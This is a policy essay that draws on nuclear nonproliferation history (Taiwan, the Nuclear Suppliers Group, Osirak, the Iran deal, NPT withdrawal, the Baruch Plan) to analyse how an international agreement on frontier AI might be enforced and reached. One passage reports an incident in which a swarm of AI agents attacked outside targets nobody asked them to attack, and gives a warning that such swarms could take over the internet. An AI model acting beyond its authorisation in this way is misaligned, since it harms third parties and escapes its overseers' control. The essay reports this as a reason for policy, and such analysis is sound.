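The United States had to press Taiwan more than once to stop its nuclear weapons work. Taiwan had begun a weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964, and had a Canadian research reactor well suited to making plutonium. In 1976 and 1977 the United States made Taiwan dismantle its equipment for separating plutonium and promise not to separate any. About a decade later, Taiwan secretly began building a new separation facility. Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official in the programme who was spying for the CIA, left for the United States in January 1988 with evidence. American officials then had Taiwan close the reactor and end the work.

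A protector loses this leverage if it withdraws its protection. Verdier reports that weapons programmes in North Korea, Iraq and Iran sped up after Soviet security guarantees became less credible in the late 1980s and Russia withdrew them in 1991.

In an AI agreement, the United States could put similar pressure on Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. China might do the same with countries that rely on it. The nuclear cases of South Korea and Taiwan suggest that such pressure can work if the protector has good intelligence and is prepared to apply pressure more than once.

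### Controlling what a bomb-maker needs

India's nuclear test in 1974 showed suppliers that their customers could misuse civilian equipment. Seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the group published a list of items that members would sell only under safeguards. It now has 48 members, and each applies the group's rules through its own export laws because the rules are not a treaty.

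The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan evaded export controls. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges, and he left for Pakistan in 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers. After building up Pakistan's enrichment programme, he sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network spread the work across countries with weak controls. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, for example, and companies in Dubai shipped them.

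In October 2003, American and British intelligence had a ship carrying parts for Libya diverted to Italy. Khan confessed on television the following February, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. The Security Council then passed Resolution 1540, which requires every country to control exports of such technology and punish private traffickers.

Supplier controls delayed many nuclear programmes and made them more expensive, but an ordinary precision workshop can make many centrifuge parts. The production of advanced chips is easier to control because only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines. Finished chips are harder to track than reactors because companies sell them in huge numbers for ordinary commercial use. An AI agreement would therefore need the cooperation of both a small group of suppliers and customs officers in countries that make no chips.

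### Bombing Iraq's reactor

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. The Security Council, including the United States, condemned the attack.

Israel prevented Iraq from using that reactor to make plutonium, but it may also have made Iraq more determined. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq's earlier work had lacked direction, and that the attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to commit to a secret weapons programme. He turned to uranium enrichment, which was easier to hide, and inspectors did not discover it for a decade. No one can know what he would have done with a working reactor, although French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have made misuse difficult.

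Israel also bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and nobody has found evidence that Syria rebuilt it. Force seems more likely to succeed against a country that has only one route to a bomb and cannot afford another.

### The Iran deal and what followed

Iran has faced all of these responses. In July 2015 it agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany to limit its uranium and centrifuges. Inspectors confirmed in January 2016 that it had taken the first steps, and the UN, the European Union and the United States lifted many of their sanctions.

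The Iran nuclear deal included an unusual way to restore UN sanctions, known as snapback. If a member of the deal complained of a serious failure to meet commitments, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. An AI agreement could likewise make penalties take effect automatically unless the parties agree to stop them.

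The United States left the deal in May 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying, and restored its own sanctions. Iran kept to the main limits for about a year, then began exceeding them in steps that it said it would reverse if it got the promised relief. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, but most Security Council members said the country had lost that right by leaving the deal. An agreement should state whether a party that has left can still use its enforcement terms.

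In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the day after the IAEA's board found the country in breach, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). American aircraft joined the attack nine days later. That August, after diplomacy had failed to restore the deal, Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, which restores UN sanctions without the possibility of a veto. The sanctions returned in late September, but Russia and China said they would not recognise them, and they could not be forced to enforce them through snapback.

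The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026. In June the United States and Iran signed a preliminary deal to end the war, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). The deal lasted only a few weeks. In July Iran struck three oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, and American forces attacked more than 80 targets in response, according to The News International's *Is US-Iran diplomacy back on the table after strikes?* (2026).

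The bombing did not end Iran's nuclear programme. Gardenswartz (2026) reported in August, in *Nuclear watchdog chief warns Iran maintains ‘many capabilities’*, that the IAEA director believed Iran still had much of what it needed. Radio Farda's Persian-language report *شورای حکام آژانس پرونده هسته‌ای ایران را به شورای امنیت سازمان ملل* says the agency believes more than 200 kg of highly enriched uranium survived in tunnels at Isfahan and at Natanz. If that material is enriched to 60%, it contains about 120 kg of uranium-235, or nearly five significant quantities.

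The IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council in September 2026. After a similar report in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and then imposed sanctions. The Council is unlikely to act this time, because Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any new measure, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran said it would accept inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

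In November, Iran's security chief said none of the country's enriched uranium would leave Iran, while American officials played down the need for more strikes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Will Not Allow Enriched Nuclear Material to Leave the Country* (2026). By December, Trump was expressing doubts about the talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

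The strikes probably delayed any Iranian bomb by damaging facilities that had taken decades to build. They also led to the IAEA losing most of its inspection access, which makes it hard to tell how long the delay is. The 2015 limits had kept Iran's programme small and visible for about three and a half years. Nobody can say how long they would have lasted if the United States had stayed in the agreement, but the strikes have so far produced no comparable settlement.

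### Leaving legally

A country can also escape a treaty's limits by leaving it. To withdraw from the NPT under Article X, a member must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. The Council can respond during that time, but the treaty gives it no power to refuse the withdrawal.

North Korea gave only one day's notice of its withdrawal from the Nonproliferation Treaty in January 2003. The IAEA had been monitoring about 8,000 spent fuel rods at Yongbyon since 1994. Once the inspectors had gone, North Korea extracted enough plutonium from the rods for several bombs. The Security Council expressed concern that April but took no action. It imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, 45 months after withdrawing.

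The NPT had let North Korea keep the material it needed for nuclear weapons until it withdrew. In 2009 the Security Council declared that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before withdrawing. It also encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to take back nuclear equipment and material from any state that leaves. These changes discourage withdrawal by a country that depends on foreign suppliers, but do little to deter one that built its own plants or does not intend to return anything.

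A country leaving an AI agreement could keep even more than one leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would have its chips, its models and whatever its researchers had learned from other members. It could return the chips, but its researchers would still know the training methods. The country might therefore be closer to superintelligence when it left than when it joined.

How much notice an AI agreement should require before a country withdraws depends on what the other members need to do in that time. One or two months might be enough if they only want to restart their own programmes at the same time as the departing country, but they need longer to make sure it cannot build superintelligence.

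Scher and colleagues choose the stricter aim. Under Article XV of their draft agreement, a withdrawing country must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A country with a million H100-class chips at $30,000 each would lose about $30 billion in hardware. If it later worked towards superintelligence, the remaining members could still use force against it.

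A government that believes its survival is at stake will probably not hand over its most valuable technology first. For the United States or China, the clause would work only if the other were prepared to threaten war. The draft mentions several ways to reduce this dependence on goodwill:

- American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently disable the other's chips.
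- New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running.
- Members could put their main data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left.

These methods are faster and less violent than an attack, but they require each government to give its rivals power over an important part of its economy. A rival might use that power in an unrelated dispute, and a hacker might steal it. These methods also make joining less attractive. A government that knows it can leave may accept limits it would otherwise refuse, so an agreement with no practical exit could have very few members.

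### Responding to an AI breakout

The possible responses to an AI breakout differ in how quickly they work and who can use them.

| Response | Who can use it | Time to take effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting frontier training | Countries near the frontier | Weeks to months | It revives the race |
| Stopping chip exports | Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines | Months to years | Existing chips keep working |
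| Other economic sanctions | Large trading partners | Often years | Self-sufficient countries can endure them |
| Sabotage or attack | Countries with strong military or cyber forces | Hours to days | It could start a war |

The threat to restart AI development is the easiest to believe, because a country that expects to fall behind will want to restart anyway. But restarting is too drastic a response to a small breach, and it increases the danger that the agreement was meant to reduce. If the main risk is loss of control, uncontrolled development in a second country does not protect anyone from uncontrolled development in the first. The threat therefore works better against a government that wants an advantage over its rivals than against one that does not believe in the danger.

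Stopping chip exports carries less risk but works slowly. Suppose a country can make no chips of its own, and the total stock elsewhere doubles every six months. A complete ban would cut its compute relative to everyone else by half in six months and by three-quarters in a year. But the country would keep its existing chips, and a large data centre could use them to break the cap within hours. A nuclear power station needs new fuel every year or two, whereas a chip needs only electricity, maintenance and occasional replacement. Export controls are therefore better at preventing a country from building up the means for a breakout than at stopping one that has begun.

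The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands added controls on equipment in 2023. These controls were a way of competing with China, not a penalty for breaking an agreement on AI. For them to enforce an agreement, supplier countries would have to relax them while China complied and restore them if it stopped.

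If these measures fail or are too slow, Article XII of the MIRI draft allows any member with credible evidence of a dangerous project to take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The member should normally try trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first. It must publicly explain the action's purpose and the conditions for stopping, avoid harming civilians where practical, and not use the action to seize territory or overthrow a government. The council reviews the action afterwards.

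Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that follows these rules. If the United States broke the cap, for instance, it would have to tolerate a limited Chinese attack on the data centre responsible. It is hard to imagine an American president doing so. The legal basis is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not an armed attack.

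They defend spelling out the use of force because a clear threat deters better than an implied one and the rules may limit abuse. They cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in 2025 as precedents. These cases make it more plausible that governments would attack a programme they fear, but Iran's surviving uranium is a reason to doubt that one attack would be enough.

### Deterrence by sabotage

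In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could deter the great powers from seeking dominance through AI, even without a treaty. If one country tries, its rivals can disrupt the project, first by covert cyberattacks and eventually by striking its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without expecting a devastating reply.

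Large data centres make good targets, since they are hard to hide and depend on power and cooling. But MAIM lacks a clear red line. A nuclear attack is an obvious event, while AI progress consists of many small improvements, some of them inside companies that rivals cannot see. A country might miss the decisive step and strike too late, or bomb a harmless project for fear of missing it.

A second concern is escalation. The victim of a cyberattack may not know whether its rival will stop there, and a missile strike on American or Chinese soil could lead to nuclear war. If both governments expect such escalation, they may doubt each other's threats. Unlike mutual assured destruction, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM requires one side to strike first.

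Countries can also protect their projects by building underground or spreading them over many sites. Suppose an attack destroys a data centre with a fifth of a country's chips. If the developer has a copy of the half-trained model elsewhere, the other chips can finish the remaining training in 25% more time. To stop the project, the attacker would have to find and hit most of the other sites too. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend keeping data centres away from cities and making the steps of escalation clear. These measures would reduce the danger of accidental war, but they would not make a dispersed project easier to stop.

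MAIM may still fairly describe how governments would behave if they became frightened enough. It is less convincing as a substitute for an agreement, because inspectors and an agreed limit would help supply the red line that MAIM lacks.

### Governments outside the agreement

A country that never joined has broken no promise, and a treaty cannot normally impose duties on it without its consent. Under the MIRI draft, members would nevertheless deny non-members the chips and factories they would need to build superintelligence, and could attack a dangerous project wherever it was. Many governments would regard this as two great powers claiming the right to police everyone else.

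Members would have some time to try less threatening methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped but didn't enforce the limits on anyone else, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They expect most countries to join once they understand the danger, particularly if membership brings security and access to AI infrastructure.

International rules against money laundering offer a model for handling non-members. The Financial Action Task Force has only about 40 members but assesses countries around the world. When it puts a country on one of its lists, banks elsewhere become more cautious about dealing with that country. An AI body could publish a similar list, and chipmakers and cloud companies could refuse to serve the countries on it. This would work best on countries that want foreign investment, for the same reason Miller gives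 for sanctions.

### Companies and individual researchers

A company that breaks the limit is first a matter for its own government, which can arrest its managers and cut off its electricity. Scher distinguishes established AI companies, which generally obey the law, from secret state projects and rogue researchers, and the same penalty will not suit all three.

Fines alone may not deter a company. If an illegal model would earn $100 billion and there is a 50% chance of detection, the fine must exceed $100 billion for the expected loss to outweigh the expected gain, even if the company also forfeits its profits when caught. Few companies could pay that much. Prison sentences for managers and the loss of the company's chips would be more credible deterrents, though a fine might be enough for careless record-keeping.

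Other members also have to decide whether to blame the government. They can reasonably judge it by whether it stops the work, secures every copy of the model it can find and lets inspectors verify both. Pakistan pardoned Khan and did not let foreign investigators question him, which left foreign governments unsure how much Pakistani officials had known.

A company could also exploit differences between countries, as Khan did. The MIRI draft gives the example of a firm in one country employing someone in a second to operate chips in a third. It would make each of the three governments responsible for preventing the part that took place on its territory.

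Governments can offer researchers other work as well as threatening them. In 1994 a group including the United States, Russia, Japan and the European Union opened a centre in Moscow that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, so they would have less reason to sell their skills abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Paying each of them $1 million a year to work on something else would cost $5 billion a year, a sixth of the value of those million chips.

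## Moving from voluntary pledges to a binding agreement

No international agreement yet limits frontier AI. Whether governments reach one may depend on the order of the steps: who holds back first, who has to join before the terms bind anyone, and how much the parties can promise before inspectors have reliable ways to check compliance.

### The Baruch Plan and the order of disarmament

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier acting for President Harry Truman, offered to give up the American atomic bomb in return for international control. As in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an international authority would run the most dangerous plants. Baruch added that countries that broke the rules would be punished and that the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto the punishment.

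Under Baruch's plan, the authority would first survey uranium deposits and take over the plants, and the United States would dispose of its bombs only after the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Every country opens its mines and plants to the authority | Every country bans atomic weapons and destroys its stock within three months |
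| Later step | The United States disposes of its bombs | Countries work out inspection and penalties |
| Who is exposed in between | The Soviet Union, which has given up its bomb project while its rival is still armed | The United States, which has disarmed and cannot check what the Soviet Union is building |

The UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan that December by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. The United States had about nine bombs when Baruch spoke and about 170 by the time the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

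A staged exchange, like Ukraine's later trade of warheads for fuel, would have been fairer but still unequal. After destroying their bombs, American scientists would still have known how to build more, while Soviet scientists were still learning. A country that led in AI and then stopped would keep a similar advantage.

Historians disagree about how much the order mattered. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe find that fear of the bomb won broad support for a radical plan, but that some of this support was weak or cynical. They also find that secrecy did harm and that policymakers mostly improvised. This suggests the American terms partly reflected what politicians in Washington would tolerate.

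David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) gives more weight to Moscow's role. Stalin ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and, according to Holloway, would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans offered. The Soviet government also feared what foreign inspectors might see, and had little reason to give up its veto in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority.

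If Holloway is right, a fairer sequence would not have saved the plan. But the lopsided sequence gave Stalin a good reason to refuse, and made it impossible to find out whether he would have accepted a better offer.

### Smaller steps before the NPT

The superpowers made more progress when they pursued narrower goals, though their first attempt went badly. In November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. They had no treaty or inspectors. A year later Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, and in February 1960 France, which had made no pledge, tested its first bomb. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and exploded dozens of bombs in about two months, including the largest ever tested. It must have prepared many of them during the moratorium.

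The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war, and some messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between the two capitals. That month President John F. Kennedy also announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to check for them and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

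Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. He took little risk, since American instruments could detect a Soviet atmospheric test from far away and the United States could resume its own. A government that stopped training AI on the same terms would find it much harder to tell whether its rival had stopped too.

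The NPT's negotiators likewise settled the prohibition before the details of inspection. Article III gave the first members 180 days after the treaty took effect to start negotiating safeguards agreements, and another 18 months to finish them. The IAEA approved the standard terms only in 1971, a year after the treaty took effect. Governments could accept this because the agency already had inspectors and about a decade of experience. Negotiators of an AI agreement could also leave the inspection details for later, but they would first need some kind of inspectorate.

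The missile crisis had frightened both governments, and that fear may explain the hotline, the test ban and the NPT. It would therefore be a mistake to give the two earlier agreements too much credit for the NPT.

### Who must join before a treaty takes effect

The NPT took effect once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 other states had ratified it. France and China joined only in 1992, so waiting for them would have delayed the treaty by more than 20 years.

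The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it cannot take effect until all 44 named states ratify it. These states had nuclear reactors and took part in the final negotiations. More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, but of the 44, China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States have not, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

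A longer list of required states can greatly reduce the chance that all of them ratify. If each state independently has a 98% chance of ratifying, the chance that all do is 94% for three states and 41% for 44. If each has a 90% chance, the figures are 73% and 1%.

The negotiators made the list long because no nuclear power wanted to bind itself while a rival remained free to test. The treaty has had some effect even though it is not in force. Its sensors operate around the world, and from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea openly tested a weapon. But its members cannot order an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect.

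A third option is to require ratification by countries that account for a set share of the activity the treaty limits. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised ones that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. After the United States, with 36%, stayed out, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which had 17%. Russia ratified it in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its entry to the World Trade Organization.

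An AI treaty would have the same problem if it took effect only once countries with a set share of the world's compute had ratified it. A high threshold would give the United States a veto and perhaps let it demand concessions in return for ratifying. It would be simpler to require ratification by the United States and China, without which a limit would achieve little, and by a minimum number of countries that make chips or host large data centres. Others could join later, provided they were too far behind the frontier to reach superintelligence in the meantime. If a third country came close to superintelligence, its ratification would have to be required too.

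### Which developer slows down first

Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose five AI companies would each slow down if enough rivals already had. The first needs none, the second needs one, the third two, and so on. Once the first slows down, all the others follow. If the first decides to wait for just one rival, none of them slows down, though all five would be willing to do so together. A contract that bound them only once all five had signed would solve this.

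Anthropic has become less willing to pause on its own. In 2023 it adopted a policy that promised to pause training if it could not put the required safety measures in place. It removed its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026, though the new policy still allowed for a delay, mainly if Anthropic was leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. By June it was arguing that a pause by one laboratory would only change who was ahead, according to Quartz (2026).

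This is a reasonable argument against going first, but every company can make it. The earlier promise also had a basic weakness because the company that made it could delete it.

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026), but they did not promise to slow down themselves.

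Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and another signatory, went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He proposed three steps:

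1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with proper attention to verification.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. It is a sensible place to start because a company can take this step alone without falling far behind its rivals, and it gives them a way to check any later promise to slow down. The second step needs government help because rivals that agree among themselves to develop products more slowly could break competition law, which exists partly to prevent such deals.

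The other large companies responded within hours. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), Sam Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace by the next morning. None of these endorsements specified a speed or a date.

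Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", largely because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wanted legislation instead, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also favoured safety talks with China while keeping chip export controls.

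Chinese leaders may see Amodei's proposal as a little like the Baruch Plan, since the United States would keep its lead and restrict China's supplies while the two countries discussed how to verify restraint. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei does not ask China to submit to inspection first and would have American companies slow down before any deal.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes a different order on behalf of the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it was serious, then negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it had to. Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China.

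His proposal resembles Kennedy's announcement but involves giving up more. Negotiators agreed on the test ban two months after Kennedy spoke, whereas the main negotiations on the NPT took about three years. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped. A pause meant to start negotiations therefore needs a deadline, and China needs some way to confirm that the pause is real.

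Lifland also estimates how long smaller steps would delay the full automation of AI research. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay it by about two months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept this up. Anthropic has also delayed a pretraining run by six weeks, which gains only two or three days because other research continues. These are medians from an uncertain model, but the differences are large enough to suggest that the pretraining delay, the most visible of these steps, is not the most useful.

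### What companies and governments promised in 2026

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page text calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, while Trump called it "morally binding". The accord mentions possible future laws, but Gan noted that it does not limit speed.

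"Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so neither the accord nor the American talks with China are specifically about systems far beyond human ability. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), China's State Council announced the talks as an "AI Dialogue" with the same purpose and a channel for "AI incidents". Neither statement set any limit on AI. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report.

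Earlier official documents show how far apart the governments are. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, treats AI as a race to win. It recommends tightening export controls and resisting Chinese influence in international bodies. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 calls for keeping AI under human control, but also for giving every country an equal right to develop it. It opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies. Neither document proposes a compute cap or a pause.

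The two leaders also describe the danger differently. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi Jinping said at the September summit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it threatens humanity. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that earlier that month Trump had blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. By the reasoning in the earlier example of two racing governments, a president who thinks the risk is low has little reason to want a limit.

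In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work. The agreement is still the only one of these between the two governments that rules anything out.

The table compares these steps with the 1963 test ban.

| Step | What the parties must refrain from | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
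|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests except underground | Each government's own instruments | Rivals may resume testing |
| Anthropic's pause commitment, until February 2026 | Training models without the required safeguards | Mainly Anthropic | Loss of reputation |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Nothing | Nobody | None |
| Amodei's first step, September | Nothing, though evaluators get access | The evaluators | Bad publicity |
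| US-China dialogue and channel, September | Nothing | Nobody | None |
| White House Accord, September | No stated speed or amount of compute | Outside evaluators and company boards | Loss of reputation |
| Military AI statement, November | Letting AI launch major strikes on its own | Nobody named | Diplomatic protest |

Like voluntary pledges, the nuclear test ban had no inspectors and no penalties. It worked because each government could detect a breach for itself and respond. An army could break a promise about how it uses its software without anyone outside knowing, so other governments could not respond.

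### Whether weak steps lead to stronger ones

Weak steps can make a treaty easier to reach by giving officials practice. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured an underground nuclear explosion at the other country's test site to compare their methods. The experiment helped settle the argument over measurement that had held up the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. American and Chinese institutes could likewise compare their methods by testing the same AI model, long before either government agreed to a ceiling on capability. A channel for communicating about incidents could also prevent a war if an AI agent from one country accidentally attacked the other's systems.

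Voluntary pledges sometimes become law. When seven companies made safety commitments to the White House in 2023, the Center for AI Safety hoped that binding rules would follow, as it wrote in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*. The next year 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish how they would measure their models' risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. In 2025 California passed a law that makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

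California has made companies' pledge to publish their safety frameworks legally binding, but not their pledge to exercise restraint. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. Pledges that are easy for companies to keep seem more likely to become law than those that would slow them down.

A weak agreement can also reduce the pressure for a strong one. The 1963 treaty cut the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, but the nuclear powers moved their tests underground, and most of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests took place after the treaty. A complete ban took another 33 years to negotiate. The White House Accord may be having a similar effect. According to Basu, Amodei called it only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

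Critics also suspect that the proposals protect the companies making them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself under a plan from the company that is winning. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei's plan would concentrate power in Anthropic. The concern is partly justified, because a slowdown tends to keep the leading companies ahead and a large company can afford auditors more easily than a small one. But rivals that trail Anthropic also supported the plan, and the same objection would apply to any limit that began today. Putting evaluators under a public body, with the power to examine the leading company first, would address more of the concern than dropping the plan would.

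Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions Anthropic's hope that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices. The company's lead also pushes others to go faster, as Amodei admits, and if the safer practices are still inadequate, they are not worth the added speed.

The gradual route may be too slow. Almost seven years passed between the hotline agreement and the NPT's entry into force, while Amodei's warning in September was about the next six to 12 months. Governments could save time by specifying in each weak step what would trigger the next. For example, the accord could have required legislation if evaluators found a serious breach, or set a date by which the companies would accept a common speed limit if their rivals did. It refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations" and doesn't specify what would trigger them.
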